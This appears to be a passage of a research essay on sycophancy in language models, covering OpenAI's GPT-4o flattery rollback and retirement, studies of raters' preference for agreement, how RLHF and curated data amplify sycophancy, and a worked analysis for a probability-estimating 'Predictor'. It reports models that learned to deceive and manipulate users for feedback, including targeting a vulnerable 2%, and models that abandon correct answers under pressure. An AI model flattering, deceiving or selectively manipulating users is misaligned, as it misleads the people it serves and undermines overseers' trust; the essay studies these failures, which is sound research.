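
In its first explanation, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. This might reduce crude flattery, which people tire of, but long-term satisfaction is still an approval signal. The company also promised more personalisation and wider user testing before release.

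OpenAI made a more useful commitment in its second explanation. It said it would treat problems such as deception, unreliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, relying on testers' impressions if necessary, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". It also promised to test for sycophancy before each release, let some users opt in to early trials, and publish each update's known limitations. Experts who spoke to Fortune (2025) thought a full solution would require substantial changes in how companies develop and train models.

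OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, the safety document released with the model in August 2025, listed less sycophancy among the model's main advances. OpenAI had scored answers for sycophancy on conversations typical of real use and used the scores as a reward signal in training. This directly discourages flattery, but only the flattery that the scoring detects. The company also told Schechner and colleagues that it had adjusted its training to keep user feedback from having too much influence.

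An October 2025 addendum to the card covered conversations with people in distress. OpenAI compared the default model of 15 August with one launched on 3 October, and added tests, including one for emotional reliance. It reported that the October model gave 65–80% fewer responses that fell short of the behaviour it wanted. OpenAI made these measurements itself, and they cover more kinds of failure than sycophancy.

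OpenAI's 2026 system card for GPT-5.5 describes estimating rates of disallowed content before release, using a sample that resembles real user traffic. The same method could estimate how often a new version flatters people in ordinary conversations, but flattery is a separate problem from disallowed content. These documents also don't establish whether a sycophancy test has ever stopped a launch.

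In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told employees that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the new, safer version of ChatGPT wasn't connecting with users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that his message linked to a memo with a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. In December, Altman told staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals" and said that the company should, for example, be at the top of LM Arena. An OpenAI spokeswoman told Schechner and colleagues that the company balances user feedback with expert review, safety systems and extensive testing.

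The reporters also found that executives had overruled employees who wanted to delay the next model, GPT-5.2, so they could improve it. The report doesn't mention sycophancy in this case, so it isn't a repeat of what happened with HH, but it does suggest that internal objections still had trouble delaying a launch.

More evidence may come from the courts and regulators. On 12 June 2026, a coalition of 42 state attorneys general served OpenAI with a subpoena for records on subjects including sycophancy and user retention, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026).

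### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

OpenAI tried to replace GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, and users objected at once. Some complained of a colder tone or felt they had lost a friend. Others objected because the change broke their workflows, as Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* notes. OpenAI reversed the decision within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*, and restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers.

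On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o a second time, on 13 February. OpenAI (2026) explained that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day and that newer models now offered controls for warmth and enthusiasm. People briefed on the decision told the Journal that another reason was the difficulty of containing the model's potential for harm. According to the Journal's report in Mint, the 0.1% could still be hundreds of thousands of people. Only subscribers could use GPT-4o, and they had to select it for each new chat, so the low share of use is weak evidence of how many people would have preferred it.

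More than 20,000 people signed petitions about GPT-4o's retirement. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes people making their own replacements. A Syracuse University researcher analysed posts from the campaign to keep the model and found clear emotional attachment in about 27% of them, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*. The model left ChatGPT on 13 February but remained available to software developers, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

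Some users credited GPT-4o with saving their lives. Others came to serious harm while using ChatGPT, and shortly before the model's retirement a California judge consolidated 13 lawsuits involving suicides, suicide attempts, mental breakdowns and at least one killing. OpenAI and some others say it remains unclear to what extent the chatbot caused such harm. The August reversal matters more than the lawsuits for understanding the influence of user approval. OpenAI had deliberately made its default model less agreeable, then restored the old one within a day in response to complaints from people who preferred it.

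### A similar release decision for a Predictor

A Predictor's developers could easily face the choice that OpenAI faced in April. Several versions would have similar test scores, customers in a trial would prefer one of them, and perhaps a colleague would think that version was a little too optimistic. The customers' ratings would seem like stronger evidence than the colleague's impression.

The Scientist AI rules forbid choosing a checkpoint by users' ratings. OpenAI also had a written standard, the Model Spec, which already discouraged sycophancy when the company released HH, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. The Scientist AI rule is easier to audit because it prohibits a way of choosing checkpoints, while the Model Spec describes how models should behave.

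The size of the effect is much less likely to carry over. OpenAI had been training GPT-4o on users' preferences, and its candidate versions could differ widely in how much they flattered people. A Predictor trained under the rules has not been trained on users' preferences, so its checkpoints should differ less in agreeableness, and choosing the one users like best should have less effect. That effect would still depend on how many versions there are and how much they differ. The Predictor is also stateless, so ChatGPT's memory problem would arise only if the Scaffold added a user's history to the question.

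A small error in a Predictor would probably last longer than ChatGPT's flattery did. Users exposed the April update within a weekend because the flattery was obvious to anyone who saw a single shared reply. Nobody could tell from one answer that a probability of 0.70 should have been 0.60, so a consistent error of that size could stay in a released Predictor until someone compared many of its answers with what actually happened.

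## Fine-tuning on user ratings

We can't tell from the April 2025 update how much of GPT-4o's flattery came from users' thumbs-up clicks. Other researchers have separately studied whether people rate agreement above accuracy and, if they do, how training on that preference affects a model.

### Do people prefer agreement to accuracy?

The early evidence comes from hh-rlhf, an Anthropic dataset in which people compared two answers from an assistant and picked the more helpful one. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma and colleagues (2023) fitted a statistical model to predict people's choices from 23 features of the answers. All else equal, people favoured the answer that matched the user's beliefs, and this feature was among the most predictive. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) also cites their finding that people sometimes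 preferred a convincingly written sycophantic answer to a correct one.

Matching the user's beliefs is often appropriate, however, because users are often right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, therefore separated cases by whether the user's claim deserved agreement. It used hh-rlhf and two other datasets: Chatbot Arena, which contains votes from visitors to a public website, and Community Alignment, which contains judgments from annotators in five countries. A language model graded each answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. It matched human experts about 92% of the time on whether an answer agreed inappropriately. The gap in the table is the share of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable answer, minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

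| | hh-rlhf | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Preferred answer was more agreeable | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Both were equally agreeable | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Preferred answer was less agreeable | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Gap, all claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Gap, valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Gap, invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

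Excluding ties, people chose the more agreeable answer about 59% of the time in hh-rlhf and Chatbot Arena, and 52% in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that this weakens the simple explanation that models learn to flatter because annotators like agreement. The preference is small on average and often largest where agreement is appropriate.

I don't think this is very reassuring for a developer who plans to train on clicks. Chatbot Arena is the closest of the three to a product's own feedback, because real users vote on answers to their own questions, and they favoured validation most strongly on moral claims that were invalid. The gap in Chatbot Arena also grew with the stakes, from 7.8 points for low-stakes claims to 16.3 for high-stakes ones, though in hh-rlhf it shrank. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also point out that a dataset full of valid claims can reward agreement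 for good reasons and still teach a model to agree more generally.

Experiments find a clearer preference for affirming replies. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. In two, people imagined themselves in a conflict from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the poster to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either affirmed the poster's actions or sided with the forum. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the quality of the affirming reply about 0.6 points higher in one experiment and 0.9 in the other. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. Those whose chatbot agreed with them rated it about half a point higher, trusted it more, and reported a 13% higher likelihood of using it again.

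The two experiments with Reddit conflicts come close to comparing agreement with accuracy, if we accept the forum's verdict as accurate. The live experiment doesn't, because nobody established who was right in the conflicts participants discussed. In the preprint, which has the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain that they instructed one version of GPT-4o to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as the opposite. Some participants may therefore have had good reason to dislike a chatbot that condemned them. The experiment also had no neutral version for comparison, partly because people tended to read neutral replies as affirming.

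Asking raters to reward objectivity may do little to reduce sycophancy. In the live experiment, participants called the chatbot "objective" or "fair" about as often when it flattered them as when it didn't.

Asking users how much they learned might work better. The Korean-language article *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (Lee, 2026) describes an experiment by Hall and Hart in which 438 people discussed a relationship problem with a validating chatbot, a challenging one, or a popular model with no special instructions. People liked the validating chatbot more and were keener to use it again, but those who talked to the challenging one felt they had learned more. The model with no special instructions had about the same effect as the validating one. This is a second-hand account, so I wouldn't rely on it heavily.

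All of these studies concern answers in sentences, mostly advice. None included ratings of bare probabilities, and we don't know how much lower someone who hopes that a remedy works would rate a prediction of 0.20 than one of 0.43.

### When training amplifies the preference

Even a mild preference among raters can have a large effect, because training optimizes for whatever they prefer. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) derive the conditions for this in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. They consider questions that reveal a user's false belief and sort a model's possible answers into those that agree with the belief and those that correct it.

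Reinforcement learning from human feedback gives each answer a reward r and pushes the model towards high rewards, with a penalty for moving far from the original model. In the ideal case, this multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(βr) and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The number β measures how hard training pushes. If the model originally agreed in a share s of its answers, the share after training is

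s·m₁ / (s·m₁ + (1 − s)·m₀)

where m₁ is the average of e^(βr) over the agreeing answers and m₀ the average over the correcting ones. Agreement therefore rises exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀.

Suppose, using invented figures, that the model agrees 20% of the time and that every agreeing answer receives one unit more reward than every correcting one. The share of agreeing answers rises to 40% with β = 1 and to 65% with β = 2. If the correcting answers receive the extra unit instead, the share falls to 8% with β = 1. If agreeing answers receive the extra unit but the model starts out agreeing only 1% of the time, the share reaches about 3% with β = 1, and a model that never agreed would stay at zero.

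Whether agreeing or correcting answers get higher rewards depends on the raters. Shapira and colleagues pair each agreeing answer with each correcting one and average the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing answer. If the reward model fits the raters' choices exactly and β is small, sycophancy rises when this average is positive and falls when it is negative.

Training on user ratings can make a model less sycophantic even when raters prefer the agreeing answer in most pairs. Suppose raters choose the agreeing answer 55% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, a log-odds of 0.20, and 1% of the time in the tenth, a log-odds of −4.60. The average log-odds is about −0.28, so gentle training on these ratings would reduce sycophancy. Harder training can increase it instead if a few agreeing answers have extremely high rewards.

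Shapira and colleagues then measured how often publicly available reward models favour agreement. They took factual questions, added a mistaken suggestion from the user, and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each. The reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of the questions. When the researchers generated several answers to a question and kept the one with the highest reward, generating more answers increased sycophancy on those questions and reduced it on the others. A model trained by reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic overall than its predecessor.

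Comparisons of released models before and after preference training are more mixed. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* cites a study of 17 models that found that alignment tuning amplified sycophancy. But *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) found an increase in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. Mixed results are roughly what one would expect from the formal analysis, which allows sycophancy to rise or fall.

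Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that the bias is worst when the person who asks the question also rates the answer, because someone with a mistaken belief will tend to favour answers that agree with it. They haven't tested this, but if they are right, thumbs-up clicks are an especially poor signal, because they usually come from the person who asked.

The paper proposes subtracting a penalty from the reward of every answer that agrees with a false belief. It calculates the smallest penalty that keeps sycophancy from rising, which is one unit in my example. But whoever applies the penalty must know which beliefs are false. That may be manageable for an assistant if developers have a set of questions with known answers. For a Predictor it is close to circular, because the developers are training it to estimate the probability that a belief is true.

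### Training on simulated users

An average over users can also hide how a model treats a few of them. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models by reinforcement learning on feedback from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users to get good feedback. When only 2% of users were vulnerable to these tactics, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving appropriately with everyone else.

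The simulated users may have been easier to exploit than real people, so we can't infer from the result how common this behavior would be in a product. But it shows that training can produce a strategy that works on one user in fifty, and that developers who check a random sample of conversations could easily miss it. Williams and Carroll don't treat further safety training, or a second model that filters bad outputs during training, as a dependable fix.

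Targeting requires some clue about who the user is, and newer work suggests that language models respond readily to such clues. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a matching user profile directly before a question, inappropriate agreement rose by about 7 percentage points across 14 models, without any training on ratings from those users. A conversation with a different persona also raised inappropriate agreement, so tailoring the answer to the right person doesn't fully explain the effect.

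Another response is to have a language model do the rating instead of people. Shapira and colleagues think their analysis supports using feedback from explicit rules or other models, which might not inherit the human raters' bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested how feedback from a model could encourage sycophancy. From 3,602 values, they selected 20 that seemed likely to make an automated judge favour it, including supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. They then trained a small Llama model with grading instructions that either emphasised or suppressed a value. After 1,000 training steps, the versions trained with a value emphasised agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than those trained with it suppressed.

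That effect is modest, given that the researchers searched for the worst values, and randomly chosen values moved the model in both directions. Still, a developer who asks an automated judge to reward "supportive" answers can introduce a preference for agreement without collecting any human ratings.

### A Predictor with two targets

A Predictor returns a number, which makes the effect of ratings easier to work out. Take the earlier statement, "Extract E shortens the common cold by at least a day." Suppose the posterior is p = 0.20, and this already includes whatever the user's opinion is worth as evidence. The user believes the statement with probability u = 0.90 and gives better ratings to answers closer to that belief. The developers fine-tune the Predictor to minimise

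(q − p)² + w(q − u)²

where q is the answer and w is the weight on the user's approval. Setting the derivative to zero gives

q = (p + wu) / (1 + w)

The logarithmic loss gives the same formula if the developers add a second logarithmic loss term, weighted by w, with the user's belief as the target. The figures below are illustrative. The last column assumes that nothing in the context reveals the user's view and that the raters' beliefs average 0.50.

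| Weight w | User believes 0.90 | User believes 0.10 | User's view hidden |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.1 | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 0.43 | 0.17 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.35 |

The answer moves w/(1 + w) of the way from the posterior to the user's belief, which is one eleventh when w = 0.1 and one third when w = 0.5.

More computation should shrink the ordinary errors of a half-trained network, but here it brings the believer's answer closer to 0.43, because 0.43 is now the target. Better evidence only partly corrects this error. If new trials lowered the posterior to 0.02, the believer would still get an answer of 0.31 with w = 0.5. This is why the Scientist AI design requires an objective whose only minimum is the posterior.

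Hiding the user's view stops the model from tilting its answer towards that user's belief, but the answer still tilts towards the raters' average belief. With w = 0.5, everyone gets 0.30, including the sceptic who would otherwise have got 0.17. Only the average matters in this objective, so the answer would still be 0.30 if half the raters believed 0.10 and half believed 0.90, even though none of them would hold that view. The attribution test can't detect the tilt towards the average.

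The same arithmetic applies to a small group like the one in Williams and Carroll's simulations. Suppose 2% of users want to hear 0.90, the others give their best ratings to 0.20, and w = 0.5. If the context reveals which group a user is in, the small group gets 0.43 and the others get 0.20. If it doesn't, everyone gets about 0.205. The average answer is the same in both cases, so checking the average couldn't reveal whether the small group was getting a different answer. This is a fairly strong argument for keeping user profiles out of a Predictor's context if its developers do train on ratings.

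Real approval won't follow such a neat curve. People may dislike a number because it is vague or because it surprises them. But for small w, the direction in which training moves the answer depends only on the slope of expected approval at the posterior, so training will raise the answer if people would prefer a slightly higher one.

### When ratings do no harm

Ratings don't change the best answer when reporting the posterior gets the highest expected approval (u = p in the formula). Developers can't expect this to happen by chance across thousands of claims, but they can try to arrange it by showing raters what actually happened and having them reward accuracy with a proper scoring rule.

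A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a score. It is proper if a forecaster can expect the best score by reporting the probability they actually hold. The squared error is an example: the penalty is (q − 1)² if the statement turns out true and q² if it turns out false. With a posterior of 0.20, the answer 0.20 has an expected penalty of

0.2 × 0.8² + 0.8 × 0.2² = 0.16

An answer of 0.43 has an expected penalty of 0.21, and an answer of 0.10 has an expected penalty of 0.17. Raters who apply this rule therefore don't, on average, reward the Predictor for answering above or below 0.20.

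Raters who know the outcome and care about the truth can still train the Predictor to give wrong probabilities. Suppose they mark each answer by its distance from the outcome, with smaller distances earning better marks. If an event has a 20% chance of happening and the Predictor gives it probability q, the expected distance is 0.2(1 − q) + 0.8q, or 0.2 + 0.6q, which is smallest at q = 0. Training on these marks would therefore teach the Predictor to answer 0 when the true chance is 20%. Giving a thumbs-up to any answer on the correct side of 0.5 has a different fault, because it treats 0.01 and 0.49 alike.

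Successes and failures also have to be equally likely to reach the raters. If users report back whenever Extract E seems to have worked, but only half the time when it hasn't, then a third of the reported outcomes are successes although the true rate is 20%. Under a proper scoring rule applied to those reports, a forecast of 0.33 would score best on average. The forecast also mustn't influence the outcome, as the footballer's does.

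When all of this holds, a short program can compute the squared error from the recorded outcome, so the human rater is barely needed. The ratings that are safe to train on are therefore mostly those that add nothing to the outcome data. Raters can only rely on their opinions when a claim won't be settled soon, and this is true of many of the claims people most want help with.

### Recording ratings as evidence

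Developers who decide against training on ratings as a reward can still store each rating as a record and train the Predictor to explain it like any other record. One such record might be "On 3 March this user pressed thumbs-up on the answer 0.43 to the question about Extract E".

The Predictor then faces two questions. The first is whether Extract E works. Bayes' rule applies to a thumbs-up as it did to the Flat Earth Society's FAQ. If users give a hopeful answer a thumbs-up 60% of the time whether or not the extract works, the probability that it works stays at 0.20. If some users have tried the extract, and the rate is 66% when it works and 60% when it doesn't, a thumbs-up raises the odds by a tenth and the probability to about 0.22, which is ordinary updating and not sycophancy.

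The other question is whether a user will press thumbs-up if shown a particular answer. With enough rating records, the Predictor might learn that an answer of 0.43 gets a thumbs-up 60% of the time and 0.20 only 30% of the time. It could report both percentages accurately and still return 0.20 for the extract. Bengio and colleagues allow such forecasts, even about reactions to the Predictor's own answers.

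The two uses differ in how the Predictor is scored. When ratings are evidence, correctly forecasting a thumbs-down scores as well as correctly forecasting a thumbs-up. When they are a reward, the Predictor scores higher by changing its answer to get a thumbs-up. One could test which use is in effect by logging the buttons as "A" and "B", so that the labels don't indicate approval, then swapping the labels throughout the data and training again. If ratings are evidence, the Predictor would learn that pleased users press the other button, and its answer about Extract E would stay the same. If button A is rewarded, the swap would push the answer away from what users like. I don't know of anyone who has run this test on a Predictor.

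There are several ways in which the separation could fail without anybody deciding to reward approval.

The simplest mistake is to record a user's opinion as a fact. Feedback forms often ask "Was this answer correct?" If the software that prepares the data stores a "yes" as a factual statement that the answer was correct, the Predictor has to fit that statement, and users' bias becomes part of its posterior. The software must instead record that a user *judged* the answer correct.

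A developer might also keep only the answers with a thumbs-up and use them as examples for further training. This has the same effect as adding an approval score to the training objective, though it looks like ordinary data cleaning. Suppose earlier versions answered the question about Extract E with 0.10, 0.20 and 0.30 equally often, and these answers earned a thumbs-up 20%, 30% and 40% of the time, respectively. The average of all the answers would be 0.20, but the average of the approved ones would be 0.22. Another round would raise the average again if the new answers also varied.

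Over a longer period, released answers can change the evidence. Cheng and colleagues found in all three of their experiments that people who received sycophantic replies became more convinced they were in the right. If a biased first version persuades its readers that Extract E works, some will repeat the claim in public, and the dataset for the second version will contain their posts. Each post will look like an independent opinion. The Predictor can discount the posts properly only if it can infer that the posters got the idea from its predecessor, and most posts won't mention where the idea came from.

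The approval forecasts also create a temptation to choose answers that users will like. Once the system can estimate how users will react to 0.20 and to 0.43, a few lines of code in the Scaffold are enough to release whichever one it predicts they will prefer.

Even if training doesn't reward the Predictor for pleasing users, developers can also introduce that reward themselves by trying several ways of recording the ratings and keeping whichever produces the Predictor that users like most. An auditor who read only the training code would miss this selection, because the code uses the ratings purely as evidence.

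## Curating the training data

Developers can make a system favour answers people want to hear without collecting any ratings, because they choose the material it learns from. For a language model, that material includes the example answers used in supervised fine-tuning. A Predictor learns from records of measurements and assertions, so its developers would have to alter the evidence. Researchers have measured sycophancy in language models after each stage of training, but for a Predictor we have to work out the effect of altered evidence from Bayes' rule.

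### Sycophancy in example answers

Yang and colleagues, who found that preference training raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, also tested the models as they were before it. They chose three small open model families, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, whose developers had released a checkpoint after each stage. Every checkpoint took three tests:

- In the rebuttal test, the model answers a question on mathematics or medicine, and the user then objects, at first simply and later with claims of authority, reasons and citations. The score is how often the model abandons a correct answer.
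- In the opinion test, the user describes their background and beliefs and asks the model to choose between two positions. The score is how often it picks the user's.
- In the advice test, another model judges whether an answer validates the user, avoids direct guidance or accepts the user's framing of the problem.

The table gives the average scores of the three families. A base model is one that has only learned to predict text.

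| Test | Base model | After example answers | After preference training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rebuttals | 68% | 55% | 52% |
| Opinions | 72% | 85% | 89% |
| Advice | 47% | 78% | 79% |

In all nine comparisons, the checkpoint trained on example answers already scored at least 92% as high as the preference-trained checkpoint. This slightly overstates the result for opinions, because a model that ignored the user would agree with them about half the time. If we count only agreement above 50%, Tülu 3 had reached 83% of its preference-trained level before preference training began.

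Yang and colleagues then looked for the source of the sycophancy in the training data. In each model's activations, they found a direction associated with agreeing with the user. Shifting the activations in this direction made SmolLM3's and Tülu 3's answers clearly more sycophantic but had only a small effect on OLMo 3. The researchers then scored samples of the training data by how strongly each activated this direction. Ordinary pre-training text scored lowest. Example answers scored about as high as preference data, but the models were trained on 7 to 43 times as many example answers, and the four highest-scoring datasets in each model family all consisted of example answers.

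This doesn't rule out human preferences as a cause. In all three families, the answers that preference training favoured scored higher on average than the ones it rejected. A more serious problem is that larger models, already trained on preferences, wrote many of the example answers. A new model could therefore learn to please people by copying an assistant that earlier raters had approved of. Yang and colleagues acknowledge they can't measure this influence because the large models' training data are secret.

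### Where the stage-by-stage studies agree

*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* separates deference, in which a claim in the question changes the model's answer, from capitulation, in which the model drops its answer when the user objects. Such scores can mix the two together. The study tested 13 checkpoints from five lines of models on multiple-choice questions.

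To measure deference, the researchers compared two quantities in log-odds. The lead is how far the model prefers its own answer to the suggested one when nobody has made a suggestion. The push is how much of that lead a suggestion removes. The model changes to the suggested answer only if

push ≥ lead

A push of 1.5 changes the answer of a model with a lead of 1 but not that of a model with a lead of 3, even though both give the suggestion the same weight. Training after the base stage multiplied the typical lead by 2 to 20. Released models therefore changed their answers less often than base models, but they didn't give users' claims less weight. This problem should be easier to avoid with a Predictor, because it outputs a probability and a tester can see the push directly.

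Every base model already deferred to claims, and it ranked their sources in much the same order as the released model built on it. For each pair of base and released models, the researchers made ten comparisons between suggestions on four datasets, such as a professor's against an unreliable stranger's. In 196 of 200 cases, the same suggestion had more influence on both models. The shared ranking wasn't always sensible, since a user who insisted on an answer generally influenced the model more than a professor who merely stated one.

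Capitulation followed a different pattern. When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the base models mostly kept their correct answers. Released models abandoned more than half of the correct answers they held loosely, and between 6% and 52% of those they held most firmly. Models already did this after training on example answers. Preference training then reduced it in Tülu 3 and increased it in OLMo 2.

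*The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026) found that both behaviours usually appear earlier. The study followed 741 checkpoints from 30 model lines. In a typical trial, the model reads a first-person account of an action, followed by a verdict of "wrong" or "acceptable" that the researchers have inserted as its own earlier answer. The user then disagrees. Capitulation is how much more often the model abandons its verdict after this disagreement than after a neutral remark.

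In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3, capitulation to a stated opinion rose from 0.24 to 0.59 within 2,000 training steps, when its developers began mixing instructions and answers into the later part of pre-training. In Apertus, a Swiss model, it was 0.10 until supervised fine-tuning raised it to 0.27. The earliest available checkpoint of K2-Horizon already showed both behaviours. Across 29 lines of models, the median change between base and release was 0.11, with increases in some lines and decreases in others.

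The two October studies disagree about when capitulation begins, probably because one tested the models' own answers and the other tested inserted verdicts. A base model may not tend to stick to a verdict that someone else wrote. At the end of its first pre-training stage, OLMo 3 abandoned the inserted verdict 46% of the time after a neutral remark. Yang and colleagues' rebuttal test also gave base models their highest scores, but their simulated users offered reasons and citations, which a model might treat as new evidence.

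All three studies nevertheless find considerable sycophancy before preference training, and find that preference training can raise or lower it. Developers who removed ratings from an assistant's training but kept the usual example answers would probably still get a sycophantic assistant.

Preference training may still determine which questions a model is sycophantic on. Huang and Cai recorded the questions each model gave way on and tried to predict them from earlier checkpoints. The base model predicted little of the pattern, while the checkpoint after preference training usually predicted most of it. Models built on the same base could differ sharply. When Hermes 3 judged an account of putting peanuts in a severely allergic friend's cookies, a stated opinion raised the chance that it would abandon its verdict from 12% to 94%. For Meta's own assistant, which has the same base, the chance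 rose only from 49% to 60%.

Testing a related model is therefore a poor substitute for auditing the released one. Huang and Cai tried to identify the 20% of questions on which the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 was most sensitive to pressure. A list based on its own preference-trained checkpoint was 90% correct, while a list based on another model built on the same base model was 50% correct.

None of these studies isolates the cause of a jump at a given stage, because the data, the training objective and the length of training all change from one stage to the next. The scores also don't measure how much of the agreement was excessive. Huang and Cai count a model as yielding even when the verdict it abandons was mistaken, and Bayes' rule requires some deference to a professor.

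The supervised fine-tuning results carry over to a Predictor only if its developers add a similar stage, since the Scientist AI design doesn't use example answers. The base-model results are more relevant to the experiment that Bengio and colleagues suggest, which would start from a pretrained language model. Such a model would already defer to claims in the question, and would give some weight to an answer that was merely mentioned. In the multiple-choice study, the sentence "One of the listed options is B" had between half and all of the effect of a professor saying that the answer was B. Researchers would need to measure both effects before applying the Scientist AI objective, or they might blame the new objective for a fault in the starting model.

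### Training a model to sound warm

Training a model on warmer-sounding answers can make it less accurate, even if the developer only wants to change its tone. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable and more sycophantic*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) fine-tuned five language models on answers rewritten to sound warmer, then compared them with the originals on tasks that included factual and medical questions. The warm models had error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher and affirmed users' false beliefs more often, especially when the user expressed sadness.

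Fine-tuning on almost anything can damage a model, so the researchers also trained some models to sound cold. Those models didn't lose a comparable amount of accuracy, which suggests that warmth, rather than fine-tuning in general, made the warm models less accurate.

One possible explanation is that people who write warmly also tend to agree with the person they are writing to. A model that has learned this association from text might become more agreeable when developers train it to be warm. Yang and colleagues' analysis of datasets of example answers fits this explanation. The datasets that most strongly activated the sycophancy direction tended to contain words such as "pleased", "glad" and "fun", and datasets that involved personas tended to score higher than the others. The lowest-scoring datasets were drier and more factual. This correlation doesn't show that removing cheerful words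 would reduce sycophancy.

A Predictor outputs a number, which has no tone, so nobody could repeat this experiment directly on a Predictor. The risk would arise if developers trained the same network both to estimate probabilities and to write friendly explanations. Because the two tasks would share weights, training on the explanations could change the probabilities. If a separate program wrote the explanations, the Predictor's estimates would not change.

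### Leaving out unwelcome studies

A team can change the Predictor's answers without directly editing its weights, by removing evidence from its training data. The following figures are invented to illustrate how large the effect can be.

Suppose ten studies investigate whether a supplement improves memory. Each study has a 0.7 probability of supporting the claim if it is true and a 0.3 probability if it is false. Four studies support it and six don't. A supportive study multiplies the odds by 0.7/0.3, and an unsupportive one divides them by the same amount. Starting from even odds, the result is

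odds = (7/3)⁴ × (3/7)⁶ = (3/7)² ≈ 0.18

which is a probability of 0.16. Now the developers remove four of the six unsupportive studies, perhaps because customers complained about them. Four supportive and two unsupportive studies remain, and the odds become (7/3)², or about 5.4. The probability is 0.84.

A Predictor could correct for this if it had learned how the developers chose the studies:

| What the Predictor has to go on | Probability |
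| --- | --- |
| All ten studies | 0.16 |
| The six remaining studies, treated as a fair sample | 0.84 |
| The six, and the rule that developers keep one unsupportive study in three | 0.32 |
| The six, the fact that ten existed, and the fact that developers removed only unsupportive ones | 0.16 |

To get 0.32, consider what a typical surviving study would look like. If the claim is true, 0.7 of all studies are supportive and survive, while 0.3 are unsupportive and a third of those survive. The supportive share of the survivors is therefore

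0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3/3) = 0.875

If the claim is false, the same calculation gives 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7/3), or about 0.56. A supportive study is now only weak evidence, because many of them would survive either way. An unsupportive study is stronger evidence than before, since it got through the filter. The odds are

(0.875/0.5625)⁴ × (0.125/0.4375)² ≈ 0.48

This assumes that the number of surviving studies gives no clue to whether the supplement works. The developers happened to keep two of the six studies, exactly one in three, but the correction is incomplete because the Predictor can't be sure that there were six.

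If the Predictor knows that ten studies existed and six remain, it can infer that all four missing studies were unsupportive, because only unsupportive ones could have gone missing. It can then recover the original answer without seeing what those studies contained.

A larger body of research can make the filter's effect worse. Suppose the supplement doesn't work and 100 studies divide as expected, with 30 supportive and 70 not. The developers keep all 30 supportive studies but only 23 of the other 70. Among the remaining 53, seven more studies support the claim than oppose it, so a Predictor that treats them as a fair sample gives the claim a probability of 0.997. If it had all 100 studies, or accounted for the one-in-three rule, it would return practically zero.

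The outcome therefore depends on how many studies the developers remove. In this example, if they keep more than three in seven of the unsupportive studies, more research will eventually lead even an unsuspecting Predictor to reject the false claim. If they keep fewer, more research will make it increasingly confident that the supplement works. A developer who removes an occasional study after a complaint will probably keep enough of them, while one who removes most of the unwelcome studies probably won't.

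The attribution test wouldn't reveal any of this, because all users would receive the same 0.84. Nor would an examination of the training code.

### What selection variables can recover

The mathematical framework of Bengio and colleagues can represent the knowledge that produced the corrected answers. Besides the variables for whether each statement is true, it has selection variables. The variable Xᵢ identifies the statement that the collection process chose as observation number i. The dataset then corresponds to the event

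Xᵢ = xᵢ and xᵢ is true, for every observation i

Conditioning on the dataset therefore means taking into account both that the statements are true and that the collection process chose them. In the supplement example, the results of the six surviving studies are true statements whether or not anyone removed the others, so the evidence of a filter is that the process chose those six.

The selection variables provide this evidence only if the prior allows that developers may choose studies by their findings. Bengio and colleagues treat the selection variables as exogenous, meaning that the causal models in their framework contain no equations for them. Any link between a study's result and its chance of inclusion would have to come from elsewhere in the prior, and the paper doesn't specify one. Under a prior in which results don't affect inclusion, the exact posterior for the supplement is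 0.84. A Predictor that returned 0.84 would be honest in the paper's sense and would have minimized its training objective.

The Predictor might detect the filter from other records. A review article might mention ten studies, or a public registry might list trials before their results are known. But the developers could remove the review too, and many kinds of research have no registry.

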